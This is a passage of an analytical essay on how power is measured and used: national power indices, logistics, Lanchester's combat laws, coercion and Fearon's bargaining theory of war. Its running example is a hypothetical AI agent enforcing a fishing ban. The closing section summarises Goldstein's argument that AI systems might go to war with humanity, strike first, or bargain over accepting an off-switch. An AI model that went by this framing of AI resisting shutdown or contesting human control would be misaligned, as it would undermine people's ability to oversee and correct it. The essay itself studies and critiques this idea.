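GDP alone would predict that Britain lost both Opium Wars. Beckley's proxy is a big improvement, putting Britain and China level in 1850, between the wars, and Britain far ahead by 1870. But a level score doesn't reflect how one-sided the first war was, and the Chinese figures for this period are little better than guesses.

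The proxy gives odd results at the extremes. Luxembourg's GDP is about a fifth of Bangladesh's, but its income per head is so much higher that it scores roughly ten times as much, even though it has only about a thousand soldiers. The formula treats wealth per person as a sign of efficiency, but some countries are too small for efficiency to make them strong.

Beckley's proxy also magnifies errors in GDP, because it squares GDP. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that Nigeria's GDP grew by 89 percent overnight in 2014, when its statisticians updated their methods. Nobody thought Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, but its score on Beckley's proxy would have risen to about 3.6 times what it had been.

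Beckley tested his measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and it predicted the outcomes more accurately than the gross measures did. When he substituted it for the usual measure in recent journal studies, it improved the statistical fit of most of them. These results support subtracting costs. They are weaker evidence of how large a lead has to be before it matters, because a correct prediction counts the same whether the lead was 2 percent or 200 percent.

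### Getting more out of the same data

A single defeat is weak evidence about whether a measure of power is any good. As Kitchen points out, the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, but few people would conclude that North Vietnam was the more powerful country. He treats power as a probability of prevailing, and testing a probability requires many cases.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, carried out such a test on militarized disputes, which are confrontations in which states threaten, display or use force. The standard measure of relative power in this field is the capability ratio:

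capability ratio = CINC of A / (CINC of A + CINC of B)

Reading A's share of the two states' combined score as its chance of winning gives the contest function with m = 1 and both sides equally effective. In 2007, China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142, which gives China a 58 percent chance, even though the United States had eleven aircraft carriers that year and China had none in service.

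Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how disputes end. They built a new measure from the same data by giving the six components to an ensemble learner, a program that fits several kinds of statistical model and combines them according to how well they predict. The program estimated from past disputes how much each component mattered and in what combinations. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score gives the chances that A wins, that B wins and that the dispute ends in stalemate. It predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio.

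An example shows how a plain average might lose so much information. Suppose country A has 10 percent of the world's soldiers and 2 percent of its military spending, while B has 2 percent of the soldiers and 10 percent of the spending. If they are otherwise alike, CINC gives them equal scores. But B spends 25 times as much per soldier, and a program that looks at the two components separately can learn whether armies like B's tend to win. It can also learn whether a component mattered more in 1900 than in 2000. Beckley's proxy has a similar adjustment built in, since it gives higher scores to countries with more wealth per person.

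An order-of-magnitude improvement can still leave most of the error. If, hypothetically, one measure removes 1 percent of the error that guessing would make, a measure ten times better removes only 10 percent. Still, the new score did well beyond the disputes used to build it. Carroll and Kenkel repeated 18 other analyses of pairs of states that had included power as a control, and found that models using the DOE score usually fitted better than those using the standard measure, both on the data used to fit them and on data held back.

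The DOE score predicts who prevails much better than the capability ratio does, though it uses no information about leadership, morale or strategy beyond what the six components happen to reflect. A good part of the ratio's failure therefore came from averaging the components, and its poor record does not show that material resources have almost nothing to do with who prevails.

A learned score doesn't explain why one side is likely to win, so it gives little guidance to an agent deciding what to acquire. It also depends on a long record of earlier disputes. States have a record going back two centuries, but companies and AI systems don't, and these results don't show how the six components would apply to them.

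### Weapons, potential and influence

The political scientist Mark Souva changed the data instead of the method. His measure, material military power, covers 1865 to 2019 and focuses on the military equipment that states already have. CINC combines existing military strength with resources such as steel and population, which may take years to turn into an army.

Whether it is more useful to count forces in hand or population and industry depends on how much time the agent has. The US Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939 and more than eight million in 1945. Counting forces in hand in 1939 would have badly underrated the United States, while counting population and industry would have overrated what it could do in the first month. For a ban that has to last twenty years, the agent's capacity to replace ships may matter more than the ships it already has. Neither count measures how well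 the forces fight, which Stephen Biddle addresses in his tests of material preponderance.

Other indices also score influence. The Asia Power Index, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, ranks 27 countries and territories on eight measures. Four resource measures (economic capability, military capability, resilience and future resources) make up 55 percent of the score. The other 45 percent comes from economic relationships, defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence. In the 2024 edition the United States scored 81.7 out of 100 and China 72.7, the reverse of their order in CINC. North Korea, with a large army and few partners, scores much lower overall than its resources alone would suggest.

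An index that combines resources and influence is closer to what people usually mean by a powerful country, but its ranking depends on the weights. Suppose X scores 80 for resources and 40 for influence, while Y scores 60 and 70. The index gives resources 55 percent of the weight and influence 45 percent, so Y leads by 64.5 to 62. If resources counted for 70 percent, X would lead by 68 to 63. Kitchen objects that the parts of all such totals are chosen and weighted in an essentially arbitrary way. There is no common unit for comparing a submarine with an embassy, and he agrees with Baldwin that most resources convert poorly into one another.

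Counting influence as part of a country's power score also makes predictions harder to test. If a country gets points because its neighbours already tend to follow its lead, a link between high scores and having followers is to be expected. Defining intelligence as success creates the same problem. An index that includes influence can describe who has it now, but explaining where it came from requires measuring influence and resources separately.

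Kitchen also criticizes the use of proxies. Military spending measures inputs rather than the capability they produce, so it rises when a shipyard overruns its budget, when veterans' pensions grow or when officials steal from a contract. It also leaves out weapons bought in earlier years. His example of a misleading proxy is the count of enemy dead, which US defense secretary Robert McNamara used as a main measure of progress in the Vietnam War. Kitchen compares national rankings to a fitness tracker, which replaces the goal of being healthy with the goal of taking more steps. A government may likewise try to raise its score instead of the power the score is meant to measure.

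His alternative is to assess one domain at a time, first asking how the thing being counted is supposed to produce the result. For the fishing ban, the count might begin with patrol ships. More ships allow more days at sea and more inspections, which affect whether a captain thinks he will get caught. If half the ships are in repair, days at sea are the better measure. One also has to ask what counts as an advantage. Having the largest patrol fleet helps little if the second-largest protects the boats the agent most wants to stop. The same questions would apply to newer measures, such as shares of the world's computing capacity.

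Kitchen also recommends simulations such as war games, in which people play the different sides and respond to one another. These can show how much each side cares, which a table of resources leaves out. A strong state may win the first round and then turn to other matters, while a weaker state that cares more keeps contesting the issue. Because the players are also guessing, war games don't settle who would win, but several rounds can show which guesses the forecast depends on.

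### Disputes that never start

Even with perfect measures of power, every test against recorded disputes would still have a selection problem. A state that would clearly lose has good reason to give way before a dispute begins, and if it does, no dispute is recorded. The recorded disputes are therefore more often those in which both sides think they have a chance of winning.

Suppose 100 fishing fleets would like to ignore the ban. Sixty have no protection, and the agent would win 95 percent of confrontations with them. A navy protects the other forty, and the agent would win 55 percent of confrontations with those. If all the fleets put to sea, the agent would win 79 of the 100 confrontations. But the unprotected captains can see that they would probably lose, so 54 of the 60 fleets stay in port. That leaves 46 confrontations, of which the agent can expect to win about 28, or 60 percent.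 Someone who studied only these confrontations would underestimate how much the agent's ships matter.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein made a similar argument about lawsuits in 1984. When the law clearly favours one party, the parties usually settle, so mostly close cases reach trial. Under their assumptions, plaintiffs tend to win about half of these trials, even if the law strongly favours one side in the underlying disputes.

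A second effect comes from the weak parties that fight anyway. A captain who sails without visible protection may know of a friendly harbour nearby or may have bribed the coast guard. A researcher who counts only ships and money will record a weak party that did surprisingly well. Weak parties without such hidden advantages stayed at home, so the ones in the data are stronger than they look, which also makes measured resources seem less important.

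Selection can also make resources look more valuable than they are. If the agent chooses to chase only slow boats, it may catch nearly all of them, and its record will overstate how good its ships are. Strong states sometimes choose their wars this way. Whether the record understates or overstates the value of resources therefore depends partly on who decides that a fight will happen. The usual worry is that it understates their value, because the weaker side can often avoid a fight by conceding. Selection also makes the success rates of threats hard to interpret.

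Carroll and Kenkel provide some evidence that power does affect which disputes occur. They repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues of how the distribution of power and benefits between two states affects conflict. Contrary to the original conclusions, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state with fewer benefits has most of the power. Such a state has a reason to demand more and the means to enforce its demand. When the stronger state already has most of the benefits, the weaker one may resent the arrangement but has little hope of changing it by force.

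Selection can't explain why the DOE score predicts outcomes better than the capability ratio, since both are tested on the same disputes. But it does limit how well an agent can use the score to predict the outcome of a confrontation that nobody has yet been willing to start. The program was trained on states that chose to fight or failed to avoid it, and a state that has always given way may differ from them in ways the six components do not measure.

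The fishing agent would have trouble judging even its own strength from experience. Its officers would report that they prevail in 60 percent of confrontations, but the agent gets its way with about 82 of the 100 fleets if the 54 that never left port are counted. To know that, it would have to find out which of those 54 stayed in port because of its ships and which had gone bankrupt.

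## Military force: destroying, seizing and holding

The fishing agent's record of confrontations is a poor guide to its own strength. It could instead trace each step by which its budget is turned into a boarding crew on a trawler. Armed forces lose some of their potential strength at every step. They lose even more if they have to control a harbour for years, which takes much more than sinking a boat in it.

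### From a budget to ships on patrol

Suppose the agent has budgeted for 100 patrol ships. With made-up figures, the losses might look like this:

| Step | What reduces the number | Ships left |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Costs overrun, so the money buys fewer ships | 90 |
| Training | There are too few qualified engineers and officers | 80 |
| Upkeep and practice | At any time, a third of the ships are in repair and a third are training | 27 |
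| Transport | A 60-day voyage includes ten days of sailing each way | 18 |
| Supply | One ship in six is waiting for fuel or parts | 15 |

On an average day, only 15 of the 100 ships are at the fishing grounds. Most of the other 85 are in maintenance or training, which is fairly normal. Navies commonly plan on about three ships for each one they keep at sea.

If a harbour near the fishing grounds cut the sailing time from ten days each way to two, a ship would spend 56 of its 60 days on patrol instead of 40. That would have the same effect as adding 40 ships to the budget.

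### How long weapons last

Ships on patrol can last for decades, but a force at war uses up its weapons. If it has a stock S, uses u weapons a day and receives p new ones a day, its stock lasts for

T = S / (u − p)

A force with 600 interceptor missiles that fires ten a day and receives one new one a day can continue for about 67 days. Doubling production to two a day adds only about eight days. Production matters much more when it is close to the rate of use.

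The twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 used up interceptors very quickly. According to press reports the following month, which cited unnamed officials, the United States had fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. Replacing them would take 12 to 19 months at the manufacturer's existing capacity of 96 a year. In January 2026, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, announced an agreement to raise that capacity to 400. The company also delivered 620 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025 and agreed to increase production to 2,000 a year, which it expected to take seven years.

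Small drones are much easier to produce in large numbers. In March 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by video, that year. It had bought about 1.5 million drones in 2024. The planned budget was roughly $600 per drone. The 2025 figures are plans, and governments at war have reasons to exaggerate, but the scale is still far larger than for interceptors.

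Drone makers can use motors, cameras and batteries from civilian industry, whereas an interceptor needs a specialised rocket motor and guidance system that few companies make. A cheap drone can't stop a ballistic missile, so a country can have plenty of drones but almost none of the interceptors it needs.

### Distance and the command of the sea

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that a country can bring less of its strength to bear the farther from home it fights. He called this the loss-of-strength gradient. In its simplest form, strength falls in a straight line:

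S(d) = S₀ − cd

Here S₀ is strength at home, d is distance and c is the loss per unit of distance. Suppose one country has a strength of 100 at home and loses 10 for every 1,000 km its forces travel. A rival 5,000 km away has a strength of 60 at home. The stronger country's forces arrive with a strength of only 50, so the rival can defend itself. If forward bases halve the loss, they arrive with 75 and have the advantage.

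Boulding also thought that cheaper transport and longer-range missiles were making distance less important. Others have disagreed, and how much distance matters probably depends on what the force is meant to do. A missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, but a garrison on the other side needs food, fuel and replacements for as long as it stays.

In 2003, the political scientist Barry Posen attributed American military reach to "command of the commons". The commons are the open sea, space, and the air above about 15,000 feet, where ground-based guns and small missiles have trouble reaching aircraft. He meant that the United States could use these areas far more than anyone else, could credibly threaten to keep others out, and would win a fight over access to them. Command of the commons lets a country move forces between regions and supply them there.

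Posen did not think this command extended to areas near enemy coasts, low altitudes or land, where local forces can do a lot of damage with cheap weapons and knowledge of the terrain. He called these places contested zones. Most of the world's sea fish come from waters within 200 nautical miles of a coast, so a navy that commanded the open ocean would still have to enforce much of the fishing ban within reach of shore-based missiles and drones.

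### Lanchester's laws

In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a way to weigh a force's numbers against its quality in combat. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives a short derivation.

Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units still fighting. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones. If every unit can aim at an enemy and move on to another after destroying it, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

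dR/dt = −gG  and  dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives the square law:

rR² − gG² = constant

If the constant is positive, only green's numbers can reach zero, so red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers.

If 1,000 units fight 500 of equal quality, the larger side has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, left when the smaller side is destroyed. It loses only 134 because its advantage grows during the fight. It starts with twice as many shooters as the enemy and has nearly four times as many after destroying half the enemy's units.

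The linear law applies when numbers do not help in this way. In a line of men fighting hand to hand, those at the back have to wait their turn. When artillery fires blindly into an area, its hits depend on how many targets happen to be there, so a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dR/dt = −gRG  and  dG/dt = −rRG

Here r and g also take account of how widely the targets are spread. Dividing again gives r dR = g dG, and so:

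rR − gG = constant

| Case | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors when 1,000 units defeat 500 of equal quality | 500 | About 866 |
| Effectiveness per unit needed to match three times as many enemies | 3 times | 9 times |
| Effectiveness per unit needed to match ten times as many enemies | 10 times | 100 times |

The contest function gave numbers and effectiveness equal weight, as the linear law does. Under the square law, numbers count for more, so a small, highly skilled force finds it much harder to win.

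Lanchester's examples show why the smaller side might avoid a general battle. He imagined 100 machine gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where neither side can pick out individuals, the gunners have a strength of 1,600 against the riflemen's 1,200 and should win. But if the riflemen lose half their men getting close enough to aim, the remaining 600 have a strength of 600², or 360,000. The gunners have 16 × 100², or 160,000, so they lose.

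Dividing the enemy can help the smaller side just as much. MacKay considers a red force with twice as many units as green, while each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins a single battle because its total strength is 4 to green's 3. If green can fight the two halves of the red force one after the other, it wins both battles and ends with about 58 percent of its original units.

The square law may also explain why armies have so many people who do not fight. If a fighting unit's effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of support units behind it, a force of fixed size is strongest when it has one support unit for each fighting unit. In the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, the Allies had about 0.8 support units per fighting unit and the Germans about 0.5.

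### A poor match with real battles

Lanchester's assumptions are clear enough to test, and they have mostly done poorly in tests. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that the equations matched American casualties on Iwo Jima reasonably well, but later studies gave them less support.

D. Willard fitted a formula to data on land battles from 1618 to 1905. One exponent in the formula should be 0 under the square law, 1 under the linear law and in between if battles are a mixture. His estimates ranged from −0.27 to −0.87. Taken literally, a negative exponent would mean that troops become better at killing as they suffer casualties.

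In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, Fain (1977) repeated the analysis on 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of the Second World War, most of which lasted two or three days. She expected a better fit because the forces were fighting for most of that time, but her exponent was −0.59. When she replaced troop numbers with a score that also took account of terrain, defences, weapons and sometimes morale, the exponent rose to 0.47, within the expected range. Even then, the correlation was only 0.30, so the formula accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in relative casualties.

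Later tests used daily records from longer battles. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that the square law did not fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War when they treated it as one battle. The law did fit when they split the campaign into three successive battles, but assuming constant casualties within each of three periods fit just as well. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reports that neither the linear law nor the square law fits the Ardennes data.

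Lucas and Turkes (2004) found in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* that no basic version of Lanchester's laws fitted either battle particularly well or did consistently better than the others. With suitable values for effectiveness, all the versions gave about the same result, so a modest fit with one is weak evidence that it is the right one.

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests, none of which established the square law or really established the linear law. It concludes that the equations have failed for land warfare. Seven of the nine tests use data from Kursk, the Ardennes or both, so the evidence is somewhat narrower than the number of tests might suggest.

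MacKay argues that we should expect the laws to fit poorly. A battle that met their assumptions would be a constant slaughter in which nobody could keep good records, and well-recorded battles tend to consist of many small engagements. This may be right, but it also means the laws describe few battles that anyone can check.

Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat did not follow the square law in the campaigns they studied, even though aircraft should have been a better case because pilots usually aim at individual planes. The relation between numbers and losses differed between attackers and defenders.

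The laws still help explain how concentration can help and what could prevent it. They do not establish whether an agent outnumbered three to one needs to be three times as effective, nine times as effective or something else.

### How forces fight

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that people who predict battles pay too little attention to how armies use what they have. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes the three explanations he compared, which are numbers (including troops, population and money), technology, and force employment (tactics, doctrine, skill and leadership).

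Biddle's own theory concerns a set of methods he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while supporting fire keeps the defenders under cover. Defenders also hide and disperse, set up positions one behind another and keep troops in reserve. Armies developed these methods during the First World War, when massed infantry could no longer survive in the open.

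An army without these methods exposes itself to the full effect of modern weapons, which have become steadily more destructive. It may lose most of its troops before its greater numbers can help. Better weapons and larger numbers help much less against an army that uses the modern system well.

He tested this on three battles that, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, seemed to favour the rival explanations:

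- In Operation Michael in 1918, German infantry broke through British lines even though the weapons of the time favoured defenders. The British had put too many troops near the front, and their defences lacked depth.
- In Operation Goodwood in 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with a large advantage in tanks and aircraft. They failed to break through a deep German defence.
- In Operation Desert Storm in 1991, a coalition led by the United States defeated Iraq with very few losses. Biddle attributed this to advanced weapons combined with Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, and thought that neither would have been enough alone.

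Biddle also used statistics and computer simulations. The Ashbrook Center reports that his theory did better than the others in every test. A review of the book, also titled *Military Power* (2005), is more cautious, saying that force employment matters as much as the forces' size and technology.

Three battles can show that numbers and technology are not enough, but not how much force employment matters in general. Force employment is also hard to measure in advance. If analysts call an army skilful because it won, they can't then use its skill to explain the victory. Biddle acknowledged that earlier predictions based on tactics and morale had done poorly.

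Many armies can't carry out the modern system of force employment, even though manuals describing it are widely available. It requires junior leaders who can make decisions on their own and units that have practised together for a long time. Even a very intelligent agent would therefore need an army that can use the method, which is a power resource distinct from knowing it.

### Destroying a target and governing a territory

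To destroy a building, an armed force needs to find it and deliver enough explosive. The owner doesn't have to cooperate, and the job may be over in seconds. Governing a city means collecting taxes, settling disputes, keeping the water running and finding out who is planting bombs. To do this, an occupier needs help from many residents and has to keep its forces there.

An occupier facing armed resistance needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, according to a common rule of thumb. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so an occupier would have needed about half a million. The invading coalition took Baghdad in three weeks with far fewer, but the United States then fought insurgents for years. The evidence for the ratio is thin, and local police can count toward it if they are loyal.

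The same rule would require 160 million soldiers and police for eight billion people, while the world's armed forces have only about 20 million active members. An agent might destroy important targets almost anywhere, but it could not occupy every country at once unless most people went along with its rule or local governments enforced it.

How often do much stronger sides fail in war? Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied 200 wars from 1800 to 2003 in which one side was far more powerful than the other. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them, but its success rate fell over time:

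| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

He measured power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. The stronger side's product had to be ten times the weaker side's, before he halved it to account for the commitments strong countries usually have elsewhere. This may make the gap sound larger than it was, since a country with 3.2 times the population and 3.2 times the soldiers would qualify even without better weapons.

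The results also depend on when a war is considered over. The four periods contain 198 wars, of which the stronger side won 141. A 71.5 percent success rate across 200 wars means 143 wins, so the remaining two wars must both count as wins for the stronger side. These appear to be Afghanistan and Iraq, the cases listed after 1999. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, so a later count might well record that war as a defeat for the stronger side.

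Arreguin-Toft argues that the combination of the two sides' strategies matters more to who wins than the initial balance of power. In his data, strong sides won about 77 percent of wars when both sides fought in the same general way, for example with conventional armies. They won only about 37 percent when the approaches differed, as when a conventional army faced guerrillas who avoided battle. Guerrillas can keep the stronger side from using its advantage in numbers, and they may only have to hold out until it decides the war is not worth continuing.

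Arreguin-Toft's comparison doesn't prove that the choice of strategy caused these results, because weak sides may turn to guerrilla war when they have popular support or good places to hide, which could themselves help them win. Other explanations include the spread of nationalism and modern weapons. The political scientist Andrew Mack pointed out that the weaker side often cares more, since it may be fighting to survive. Arreguin-Toft replies that this helps explain why strong sides lose but not why they lose more often than they used to.

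Like other records of conflict, these figures also leave out the weak countries that gave way without a fight.

### What AI changes in armed forces

Armed forces already use AI to find targets in images and to steer drones. When jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, onboard software can keep it heading towards a target. Autonomy may also let one operator supervise several drones, which would reduce the need for trained pilots.

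The supply of munitions can limit how much an army gains from finding more targets. Suppose an army finds 50 targets a day and has enough munitions to strike 80. If an AI system raises the number found to 500, the army can strike 80 a day, so finding ten times as many targets produces only 60 percent more strikes. The army can also choose the most important 80 from a much longer list, which may be worth more than the extra strikes, but it needs more munitions to hit many more.

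Human review can become another bottleneck. Ten officers working eight hours each can spend almost ten minutes on each of 500 targets, but less than one minute on each if the system finds 5,000. The MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review, describes a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that people overloaded with data may just keep pressing "accept". A person would still formally approve each strike but would exercise little judgement.

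The review found little evidence about what happens when armed forces use AI. It names a 2024 paper on Israel's reported use of AI targeting systems in Gaza as one of the few works it covers about a real deployment. Most of the other works discuss possible risks, so estimates of AI's effect on who wins wars are still largely guesses.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, look at more general AI systems and do not cover the final stages of targeting. They work at OpenAI, which sells AI to governments. None of the senior national security figures they interviewed was confident that they could predict how AI would affect relations between states.

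Much of the paper is about weapons research. In one imagined case, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace. This could make submarines easier to find before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. The effects could be very large, because several countries rely on hidden submarines to deter nuclear attack.

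This case shows what such a speed-up would mean, but it is not evidence that one will happen. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote Microsoft's chief executive on compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that better predictions from wrong theories could slow science. Even if a laboratory designed a better sensor in a week, a navy would still have to build thousands and put them in the sea.

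The paper also considers traps that look attractive for several moves and turn bad only later. If a trap becomes visible only at the eighth step, a planner must look eight steps ahead to detect it, and looking seven ahead doesn't help. A small improvement in planning could therefore suddenly make a new kind of operation possible. It remains unclear how often real wars contain such traps and whether commanders know enough to calculate eight steps ahead.

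War games give some reason for caution about using AI to plan. In a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, summarised in the MINT Lab review, language models behaved much like human experts on average but differed on important actions. The results also changed with how the researchers described the situation. Newer models may do better, but behaving like experts on average would not be enough if they still differed on when to open fire.

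Many of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would determine how much AI helps armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared an army that cannot absorb the technology to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Officers have to change how they train, plan and make decisions, and they need to know when a system is likely to be wrong.

Computing capacity could become an important military resource. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's capacity would make discoveries decisively faster, but they leave the question open. They suggest measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how long it would need to redirect its computers in an emergency. The second measure matters because a country may have many computers that its armed forces cannot use in time.

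AI could ease shortages of analysts, pilots and planners much sooner than shortages of explosives, rocket motors, ships or troops who can hold a city. Robots might eventually do some of the work of occupation, such as watching streets or guarding buildings. The occupier would still have to build them and keep them repaired and supplied in the city, and it would still need people to run the port and pay taxes.

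## Coercion by threat

An agent that wants to ban fishing but can't occupy every port can try to frighten the people who run the ports into enforcing the ban themselves. A threat that works takes few resources, because the agent never has to carry it out. With 15 patrol ships at the fishing grounds, the agent might seize 15 boats a day, but fear of seizure could keep hundreds of captains at home.

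In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained how the ability to hurt can produce compliance. The target has to know what the agent demands and believe that it will be harmed if it refuses. It also needs an assurance that it won't be harmed if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, quote his remark that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". A target that expects to be harmed either way has no reason to comply.

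### When the target complies

Let V be the value of what the target would give up and H the harm the agent threatens. Let q be the chance of that harm if the target refuses, and r the chance of it if the target complies. Refusing costs the target qH on average, and complying costs it V + rH. It therefore complies if

V < (q − r)H

Suppose the concession is worth 30 to a fishing company, the harm is 100 and q is 0.5. If r is 0.1, the right-hand side is 40 and the company complies. If r is 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 20 and the company refuses, even though it believes the threat just as much. Like Dahl's measure of power, the condition depends on a difference between two probabilities.

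The condition also shows how overwhelming strength can weaken a threat. A stronger agent is more likely to punish refusal, but it can also more easily come back for more after the target has given in. With made-up figures and the same harm of 100:

| Agent's strength | q | r | (q − r)H | Response to a demand worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | Refuses |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | Complies |
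| Overwhelming | 0.95 | 0.7 | 25 | Refuses |

Strength may also increase the harm. If the overwhelming agent could do harm of 200, the right-hand side would be 50 and the target would comply. But once q is close to 1, more strength can hardly raise q further, while r can still rise.

When an agent threatens many targets at once, q, the chance that a target who defies the threat is punished, depends on how many others defy it. If 15 patrol ships can catch 15 boats a day and 30 captains sail, each has a 50 percent chance of capture. If 300 sail, the chance is 5 percent. Captains who would lose 30 by staying home and 100 by being captured will stay if they expect fewer than 50 boats at sea, and sail if they expect more. The same patrol ships could therefore deter all the captains or very few, depending on what the captains expect of each other.

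Assurances are easier to give with deterrence than with compellence. A captain in port can see that the agent is leaving boats there alone, but a captain who has to hand over his nets can't tell whether the agent will want his boat next. Schelling thought it was hard to show in advance that one would keep a promise not to make a second demand, except through a long record of keeping such promises.

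Cebul and colleagues use this problem to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker countries. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply if he thought Washington would remove him anyway. Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances before giving up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011, the United States joined a military intervention against his government, which probably made other governments less likely to believe similar assurances.

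A 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans also tested the idea. Respondents read about a future crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. The survey also varied whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed for more.

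Chinese superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in its assurance by about 0.18. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by 0.34 and barely changed belief in the threat. Overall, superiority reduced respondents' willingness to resist by 0.18 points on a four-point scale, but restraint reduced it more, by 0.29.

The survey therefore supports both halves of the argument about strength, but it doesn't show that strength backfires overall. The median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so q could still rise considerably. Governments facing a real attack might also weigh the two considerations differently from members of the public reading a story.

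### Why bargaining still ends in war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments fight. War destroys things both sides want, so there should be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose the agent and a coastal state dispute a fishing ground worth 100. The agent has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a fifth of the value. The agent can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from war, and the state can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. Any division that gives the agent between 48 and 68 is therefore better for both than war. This range is 20 wide because war would destroy 20 of the ground's value.

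Bargaining can fail because of private information. Suppose the agent and a state are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that value. If the agent thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will want at least 64. If the state thinks the agent's chance is only 50 percent, it expects 40 from war and will concede at most 60, so no division satisfies both. They could in principle compare what they know, but each side gains by appearing stronger than it is, and revealing a war plan may ruin it.

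War can also start when both sides agree about the odds but can't commit to a deal. Suppose an agent and a state are disputing ground that yields 100 a year for ten years. The winner of a war would keep the ground for the remaining years, but the war would destroy a fifth of its yield. The state is building a navy that will cut the agent's chance of winning from 60 to 20 percent after the first year. If the agent attacks now, it can expect 480. The state might offer it 50 a year, or 500 in all, which would be better for both of them than war.

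But from the second year, the state could expect 64 a year by fighting, so it would leave the agent at most 36 a year. Even if the state gave up the whole first year's yield, the agent could count on at most 100 + 9 × 36 = 424. The agent therefore does better to attack at once, even though neither side has made a mistake.

### Goldstein on AI systems and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to future AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would lose too little in a war for bargaining to matter.

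Goldstein expects private information to be a serious problem. A score on a test of AI capabilities does not show how likely an AI system is to win a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Even familiar weapons might work differently, since biological weapons, for example, do not affect computers. He concedes that two equally uncertain sides might still agree on the odds. But he thinks people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people will be slow to see an AI system as an opponent they could bargain with.

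The commitment problem arises because AI systems, like the state with the growing navy, keep improving. Humanity might have a reason to attack before the systems become stronger, and the systems might strike first because they expect this. Goldstein notes Fearon's later argument that rational parties may be able to bargain through a gradual change in power, so Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in capability. Some deals would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would make the systems weaker, and being allowed to improve themselves, even within limits, would make them stronger.

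He also worries that a war would be hard to keep limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight an all-out war. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes kept wars limited by recognising the same obvious lines, such as a coastline or the non-use of nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians, so they would have fewer such lines to recognise.

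Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and making AI systems more like people. He also suggests giving them territory or a role in democratic politics.

Goldstein's argument about power shifts seems the strongest, because it doesn't require anyone to misjudge the odds. The comparison with a rising state is imperfect because AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity, whereas a state can usually build its navy without its rival's help. People could therefore slow AI systems' growth without going to war, although a system that expected such a limit might act before people imposed it. The argument also assumes that AI systems could act together well enough to fight. Goldstein describes several ways this might happen, including civil war within a weak state, but the history of wars between states can't show how likely any of them is.

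### How often threats work

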